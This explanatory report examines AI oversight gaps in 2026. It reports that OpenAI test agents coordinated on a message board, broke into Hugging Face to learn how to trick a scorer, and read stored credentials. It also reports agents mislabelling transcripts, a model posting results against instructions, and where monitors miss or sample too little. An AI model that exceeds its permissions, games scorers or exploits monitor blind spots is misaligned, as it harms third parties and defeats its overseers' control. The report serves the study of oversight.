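- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and advised that the test didn't have to stop.
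- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident. They removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board. The tests resumed two days later.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
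- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network and begin stopping the tests.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When the two companies compared what they knew, they realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its involvement in the attack. Until then, Hugging Face had been unable to say publicly which model was behind it, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

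OpenAI's staff and tools picked up many of the early signs. At least two groups of staff had come across the message board before the leaders dealt with the outage. But this information didn't reach the people who most needed it, and those who did investigate in June saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that the early signs should have triggered an earlier response, and has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the test, but for the most severe alerts OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

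The lack of monitoring was a separate failure. OpenAI used AI systems to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not during these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks studying this attack. However, even a mediocre monitor would have had some chance of catching the agents.

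OpenAI explains in its technical report that its monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads such as these tests. So OpenAI seems never to have extended this check to the tests, rather than having removed it to save time. The models became capable enough to need more oversight than the tests had, which is one way an oversight gap can open. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether competition or haste contributed.

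### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online.

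Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and put much more effort into deceiving the scorer. This makes the missed warnings more worrying, because staff failed to stop agents that mostly weren't trying to hide from them. Agents that did try to hide would probably be harder to catch.

The investigation can't settle who at OpenAI should have acted. The investigators spent six days on site, and according to METR, OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. They used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Greenblatt notes that their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI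 itself. It is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company, but no outsider has checked it in as much detail as the agents' behaviour.

The public first heard of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, disclosure would have depended largely on OpenAI. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, who thought that even this attack would seemingly not be reportable under the California, New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI also revealed that summer that an unreleased model had posted its test results on GitHub against instructions. Transformer estimates that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident.

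Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue would be expected to favour openness, since his company's business is sharing AI models openly. But he has a point here, because OpenAI connected the two investigations only after Hugging Face had made its own public.

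### Isn't this just product testing?

Companies in every industry test products before selling them, often with the safety features off. A Transformer article gives the hypothetical example of General Motors letting employees race souped-up trucks inside a closed arena, where crashes can't hurt anyone outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is more like a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers. His comparison fits the Hugging Face attack better. But test flights are normal too, and a crash is a reason to make the rules for them stricter rather than to sell untested planes.

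Developers also have a good reason to test a model without some of its safeguards. If a model refuses every request to hack, its developer learns little about what it could do if the refusals failed. This justifies switching off refusals and filters, but not the monitor that tells staff when an agent has left the test. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all tests where models as capable as those in the incident can use tools.

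The gap between internal and public safeguards extends beyond OpenAI. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, Fortune, 2 October 2026) reports remarks that Alan Chan, who co-wrote the article on an intelligence explosion, made to reporters in Washington on 29 September. Chan said that models inside the companies have often not been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not name any. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

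When OpenAI repeated the cybersecurity test with its public safeguards, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The experiments are preliminary, but they support another of Chan's points, that published safety tests may not represent how companies use their models internally. A model may behave much worse in the version researchers use than in the one customers get.

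The Hugging Face attack also shows a problem with the proposal to test models before internal use, because the agents attacked during a test. Agents had started using a message board in May, while OpenAI was still training models. Oversight that begins only after a model has passed its tests comes too late to prevent damage the model can do during them.

Companies have strong reasons to protect their own systems. Their models and code are among their most valuable property. At OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that was supposed to detect them. OpenAI has also sometimes given up useful AI for safety. After the GitHub episode, it withdrew the model until it had improved the safeguards, although no law required this. An employee quoted by Transformer called the model "well loved" and said that withdrawing it slowed the company's own work.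 OpenAI also paused training after the Hugging Face attack, at what it describes as significant cost.

These reasons are strongest when the company itself is harmed and can see the damage. Hugging Face bore part of the harm in July, as third parties do in the earlier examples of skipped checks. A company that wants to protect itself may also lack the information it needs to do so. The staff who let the test continue in June had good reason to protect OpenAI's network, but they misjudged the danger.

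Security alerts are also better at catching break-ins than the hidden research flaws discussed earlier. Transformer describes how a model could fudge a few numbers, bury an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. It might do this without any larger plan, for example because it was trying too hard to complete its instructions. There would be no outside victim to report it. The risk is greater when a company uses AI for everyday research and not only in tests, because a test ends and somebody looks at the result.

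## How far has AI research already moved from people to AI?

To improve an AI model, somebody has to think of an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiment and work out what the results mean. Until about 2023, people at AI companies did nearly all of this. AI systems now write most of the code at some of these companies and help with the other steps. People still make most of the important choices, and estimates of how much faster research has become vary widely.

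### How automation changes the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated research could widen or narrow the oversight gap. Volume is the most immediate problem. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By November, Pistillo and colleagues report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the amount of output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand.

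The work may also become harder to judge. An AI doing research could use unfamiliar mathematics or make errors that people don't expect. Pistillo and colleagues add that when AI starts to set research priorities, people may lose track of which goals it is pursuing and why. A research plan that neglects a promising safety method can look reasonable, which makes the flaw harder to notice than a crash in code.

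If companies need fewer researchers, fewer people will be available to check the work, and decisions about dangerous capabilities could be left to a few staff. Those who remain may know less about the details. One employee quoted in Anthropic's June 2026 article on AI that builds itself had not written any code for about five months. In another comment, an employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic picked these remarks from internal discussions, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

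If each model helps to build the next one sooner, people also have less time to verify that each one is safe before it starts work on its successor, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors). A six-week safety review fills about a quarter of the time between models if a new one arrives every six months, and about half if one arrives every three months.

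Automation can also help overseers by freeing time for checking, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution that researchers may instead use that time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. The paper compares the helpful case to the move to higher-level programming languages. Programmers once wrote detailed instructions for the processor, but now a program called a compiler produces those instructions from their code. This lets them write far more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. However, AI agents are not yet as dependable as compilers, in which bugs are rare.

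AI can also speed up safety research. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells.

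In a sample week in July 2026, safety research still received only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. These shares are a rough guide to effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on automation. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The count covers lines of code that went into production. It may be too low, because Anthropic can't identify all of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share had passed 90% by November.

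In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity, not quality. The GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite also found an eightfold rise in lines of code, but only 30% more releases. Some of Anthropic's extra code is for useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

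Staff estimates of their own productivity are less informative. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy having no AI if its technical employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The article calls a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

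By October, employees in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, put the figure at about 12. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

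Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice was poor. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at choosing next steps, but the test gives no reason to think that they choose better than researchers in general.

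### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which has also drawn up a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one. The scale has six levels, from AL0 to AL5. The lowest means no AI involvement, and the next two cover lighter kinds of help. The top three matter most here:

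- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5, fully autonomous: AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

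According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal records from July, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rated the level of AI contribution.

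Claude therefore did much of the measuring of its own share of the work. A separate rater is better than none, but similar models may make the same mistakes. The records could also mislead any rater, human or AI. If two researchers settle the direction of a project over lunch and one then types an instruction to Claude, the written record shows only the instruction. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks any leading developer could reproduce the index with its own data and have a third party validate it. That would help with both problems.

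The work may have changed less suddenly than the rise to 26% in about six months suggests. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude could have moved them all to AL4 at once. Still, the trend is clearly upward, which is consistent with the figures on code.

The index measures very little about oversight. At AL4 a person supervises by definition, but a project gets the same score whether its supervisor reads every result or glances at a summary. More AI-led work means more to supervise, and whether the gap grows depends on what the supervisors do.

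### Has research become faster?

METR examined Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

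METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one. This calculation treats the causes as separate, but they may have reinforced one another.

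*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other labs. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks.

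Outsiders also can't see the models that show the change most clearly. Three unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, though Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

According to METR, people still run the research. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

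Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but withholding the evidence leaves the public with the least access to it when AI is contributing most to research.

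The measurement also affects when Anthropic adds safeguards. The company's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Rodriguez explains, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If a company waits for a clear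 measurement before it strengthens oversight, AI may already have sped up its research by the time the safeguards are in place.

### Where research still needs people

AI still fails at some research that people can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, which is a problem for anyone who oversees research by reading reports. Good benchmark scores don't always lead to faster work.

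This fits the trial by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers and the original researchers rejected both. It also fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists. The evidence suggests that AI has taken over most of the coding and many well-defined experiments, while people still supply most of the new ideas and decide which results to believe. Anthropic's success with the weak-supervisor problem is one exception.

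### The warning from September

If AI assistance speeds up research, AI that can assist even more could arrive sooner. In the same paper, published in September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues examine whether this loop could compress years of progress into months. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Infocom reports that they signed in a personal capacity and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper.

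Much depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers.

- If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, and progress fades.
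- If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

A study of three areas of AI research, which the paper cites, produced central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks. The share of it made during a two-week safety review would rise from about 4% to nearly 40%, and a company would have a much stronger reason to shorten the review.

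Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Experiments might need more computing power as models grow, in which case the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training data could run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and large training runs take months. They also say that productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to start the loop. So they present an explosion as a serious possibility rather than a forecast. Oversight can erode without one, because reviewers can fall behind even if research only doubles in speed.

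The paper says that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that current reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' own use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. It asks governments to consider requiring companies to report, among other things, the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they decide to expand internal use, where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. Faster research might also help with safety, and AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond.

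### What happens when review becomes the bottleneck?

Anthropic's code review is a good test of whether automation is eroding oversight. As Claude helped the company's staff produce more code, people could not review it fast enough. A company in this position can slow down until the reviewers catch up, add reviewers, review each change less, or do some of each.

Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would take a fifth of the time if nothing else changed, so the company has a lot to gain by removing it. But the idle time doesn't show that anyone is checking the work carefully. An engineer who divides the day equally between five agents could leave each of them idle for 80% of it without closely examining what any of them did. About 70% of researchers at OpenAI use four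 or more agents, according to Infocom.

Any slowdown has not kept output near its old level. Discussing the eightfold rise in code, Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time on other tasks that grow in step with the code, they could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. These assumptions are Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

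The same reasoning applies to review. If engineers spent 10% of their time reviewing code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code per engineer at the same pace would now take 80% of their time. If they spent more than 12.5%, it would now take more time than they have, and the practical limit is lower because engineers have other work. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of time its engineers spent on review, but unless it was small, they can't be reading all the new code as slowly as they read the old.

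This doesn't mean the company is careless. Reviewers may have better tools, and much of the extra code may be simple or unimportant enough to skim. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If the code has fewer mistakes, it needs less checking per line.

Anthropic has also added an automated Claude reviewer, which now reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. When the company reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this tool would have caught about a third of them. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds to human review. But the exercise didn't test whether it would catch the bugs that people normally find, which would matter more if the company used it to replace human review. Across agents' activity as a whole,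 people already see only a tiny selection of what automated monitors flag.

Human review may be getting less careful, though the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's report that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand", but the report gives no estimate of how often this happens. In the open-source projects Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, while the share of changes with a human reviewer stayed about the same. Something similar could be happening inside Anthropic, but its published figures don't include comments per line or time per review.

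Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most open-ended tasks. A Claude model acting as judge rated 76% of sessions on such tasks as successful in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Corrections could have fallen because Claude made fewer mistakes or because busy staff noticed fewer of them. Missed mistakes could also raise the success rate, since a session can count as successful partly because the user didn't need to correct anything.

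On balance, the data suggest that Anthropic has slowed some work, added automated reviewers and probably reduced the human attention given to each line. They can't show whether the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it achieves has grown. To find out, a company would have to track how many AI-made errors get past its reviewers, as in the retrospective study described earlier, and how its people spend their time, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues list among the most feasible measures to start with.

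## If AI does the checking, is oversight lost or kept?

When a company's AI agents produce more work than its staff can review, the company can use other AI systems to review it. Narayanan and Kapoor would count this as a form of human control. The controls they list in *AI as Normal Technology* include language models that judge whether an action is safe, systems that pass uncertain decisions to a person, and simple, reliable AI that oversees more capable AI. People would design these controls and step in when something went wrong.

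Defenders of the reply object that this moves people further from the event, because people reading alerts see only what the monitor has selected, not each action as they would if they had to approve it. If the monitor and the agent are similar models, the safeguard also depends on the technology it is meant to guard against. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. Roon thinks people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

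### People against an automated checker

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from a test with planted errors. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, normally asked users to approve risky actions, and they approved 97% of the requests. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who coded in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

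The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed the same.

Only six testers blocked a command that the classifier had let through, so a tester and the classifier together would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only about 5% of the 116 that it missed.

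The testers had no code of their own to protect, and Anthropic benefits commercially if its agents can work for longer without interruption. The experiment also tested human oversight in its least favourable form, a long series of small approvals. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command late in a long series, though it doesn't prove that they reject the right plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

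The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. When Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples of misbehaviour, it missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. It also blocked about a fifth of the acceptable actions. An agent that exceeds its authority may be harder to recognise than one that issues an obviously destructive command.

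*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many models as monitors and found that those that caught more misbehaviour also tended to raise more false alarms. The models were especially likely to miss biased reasoning and flattery of the user, which leave less obvious evidence than a forbidden command. This is a concern for AI research because a slanted conclusion could do more damage there than a deleted file.

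### What do Anthropic's monitoring figures mean?

Anthropic runs two kinds of monitor over the roughly 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor screens every action before it happens. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. An offline monitor examines agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious to people.

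People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every 1 to 2 million.

Those ratios don't show whether the system works. Suppose that 40 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain something serious. If the automated review ranks cases well, all 40 will be among the 50 that people read. If it picks cases at random, people will find one of the 40 about once a year. People read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts in both cases. If the offline monitor doesn't flag the worst case of the week, people won't see it, however well the review ranks the rest.

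The block rate of one in 47,000 decisions is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the online monitor missed. Assuming every block was correct, the monitor let about 2,600 dangerous actions through in August if it catches 89% of them, and about 90,000 if it catches only 19%, as auto mode did in the stress test.

Outsiders would need to know how often the system misses problems to judge it. Anthropic could measure this by planting known problems among the agents' real work. Engadget lists coverage, review time and the rate of flags among the oversight measures Anthropic proposes, but doesn't mention a miss rate.

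OpenAI has published a comparison that comes closer. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the most severe alert. This is encouraging, but the problems that busy employees notice are probably the easy ones, so a monitor could catch all of those and still miss most of the subtle ones.

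Independent tests help because a company may miss weaknesses in its own monitor. According to rud.is's (2026) reading of Anthropic's August risk report, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. METR has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Speed also matters, because the online monitor can stop an action before it does harm, while the offline monitor can only report what has already happened. In the OpenAI case described earlier, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began to review the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built for its test environments after its own agents broke into outside systems. When the classifier detects an attempted escape, it blocks the action, ends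 the task and alerts a person. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of automatic stop, which doesn't rely on anyone reading an alert in time.

But a monitor that judges one action at a time may miss a problem that builds up over many. OpenAI says checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the work as a whole is going wrong.

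### Where no monitor was looking

Anthropic's monitoring coverage is complete on its main platform. But according to rud.is, it sampled only 0.2% of activity in the part of the company's systems where all the cyber incidents in the risk report took place. At that rate, a single incident has a one in 500 chance of being in the sample.

The risk report also describes an employee whose AI use the automated monitoring didn't cover. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. That agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic learned about these agents from the deletion.

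A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. A count of alerts would therefore have shown zero whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

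AI can search far more old records than people can, but it can also miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic found the three break-ins mentioned earlier by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Representative Casar's office noted in a letter that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. Among them it found a fourth case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later sweep covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

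In these cases, the problem was mostly that people had failed to point the AI at the right place or to confirm that it was running, not that the AI misjudged what it saw. Better AI monitors wouldn't fix that, but people who check the monitoring itself could, and so could an outsider who asks for the records.

### Shared blind spots

The most serious objection to AI monitors is that they may fail on the same cases as the agents they watch, or as each other. Suppose that each of two monitors misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

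share that both miss = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, then out of 1,000 such actions, 10 get past both when the misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 55 get past both. If the correlation is 1, 100 do, because the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so they counted only agreement beyond what chance would produce. They then had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen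 family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and found that models from the same developer shared more mistakes. This is a problem for a company that wants to use its best model to monitor other copies of that model. Both papers tested models that are now old, mostly on exam-style questions, so they give little idea of how much today's monitors share the mistakes of the agents they watch.

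Companies can reduce the overlap by using monitors from different developers, or at least of different designs, but giving the monitors different evidence may help more. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to pay an invoice. If three strong models judge the payment by reading the same e-mail, they are "one monitor counted three times", because a false e-mail can mislead all of them. A check against the company's own purchase records would be more independent, even if a much weaker model made it. The paper found that published designs rarely work like this.

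People can also read some of the work. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with three models that researchers had deliberately made into saboteurs. An automated auditor working alone identified one of them. When people read the transcripts that the system had flagged, they identified all three. Three saboteurs are weak evidence, but the result suggests that having people read 50 well-chosen cases a week could be very useful.

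People who read only flagged cases can't see what the monitor misses, so they also need to read some transcripts at random. This works only for common problems. If staff read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 870 had a problem they would recognise. With tens of millions of transcripts a week, tens of thousands of them could still have such a problem.

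Planted errors are more useful for rare problems, because the tester knows how many were planted. But somebody has to think of them, and if the company's own model writes the test cases, it may leave out the kinds of error that the monitor can't detect.

None of these remedies fully deals with a checker that has aims of its own. In Anthropic's simulations, AI agents assigned to label transcripts sometimes mislabelled them to influence what happened later. A monitor that did this could pass a test with planted errors if it recognised the test, so its developers would need evidence other than its answers.

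### Do people still understand what they approve?

Monitors can stop a bad action, but they don't show whether anyone at the company understands the research its agents are doing. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing this with a "comprehension audit", which examines the people responsible for a piece of work rather than the work itself.

An auditor picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of up to 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Members must explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they reached their conclusions. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. The auditor looks for evidence that they understood the work when they approved it, rather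 than learning about it just before the meeting.

The standard requires only that somebody on the team can answer questions about each important aspect, so no single person has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want individuals to face no penalty, so that they have less reason to bluff.

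The audits sample contributions at random. If a team would fail on a share *f* of its contributions, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits are 99% likely to find a failure. When 5% would fail, reaching the same likelihood takes 90 audits. A modest programme would therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single experiment that nobody understood.

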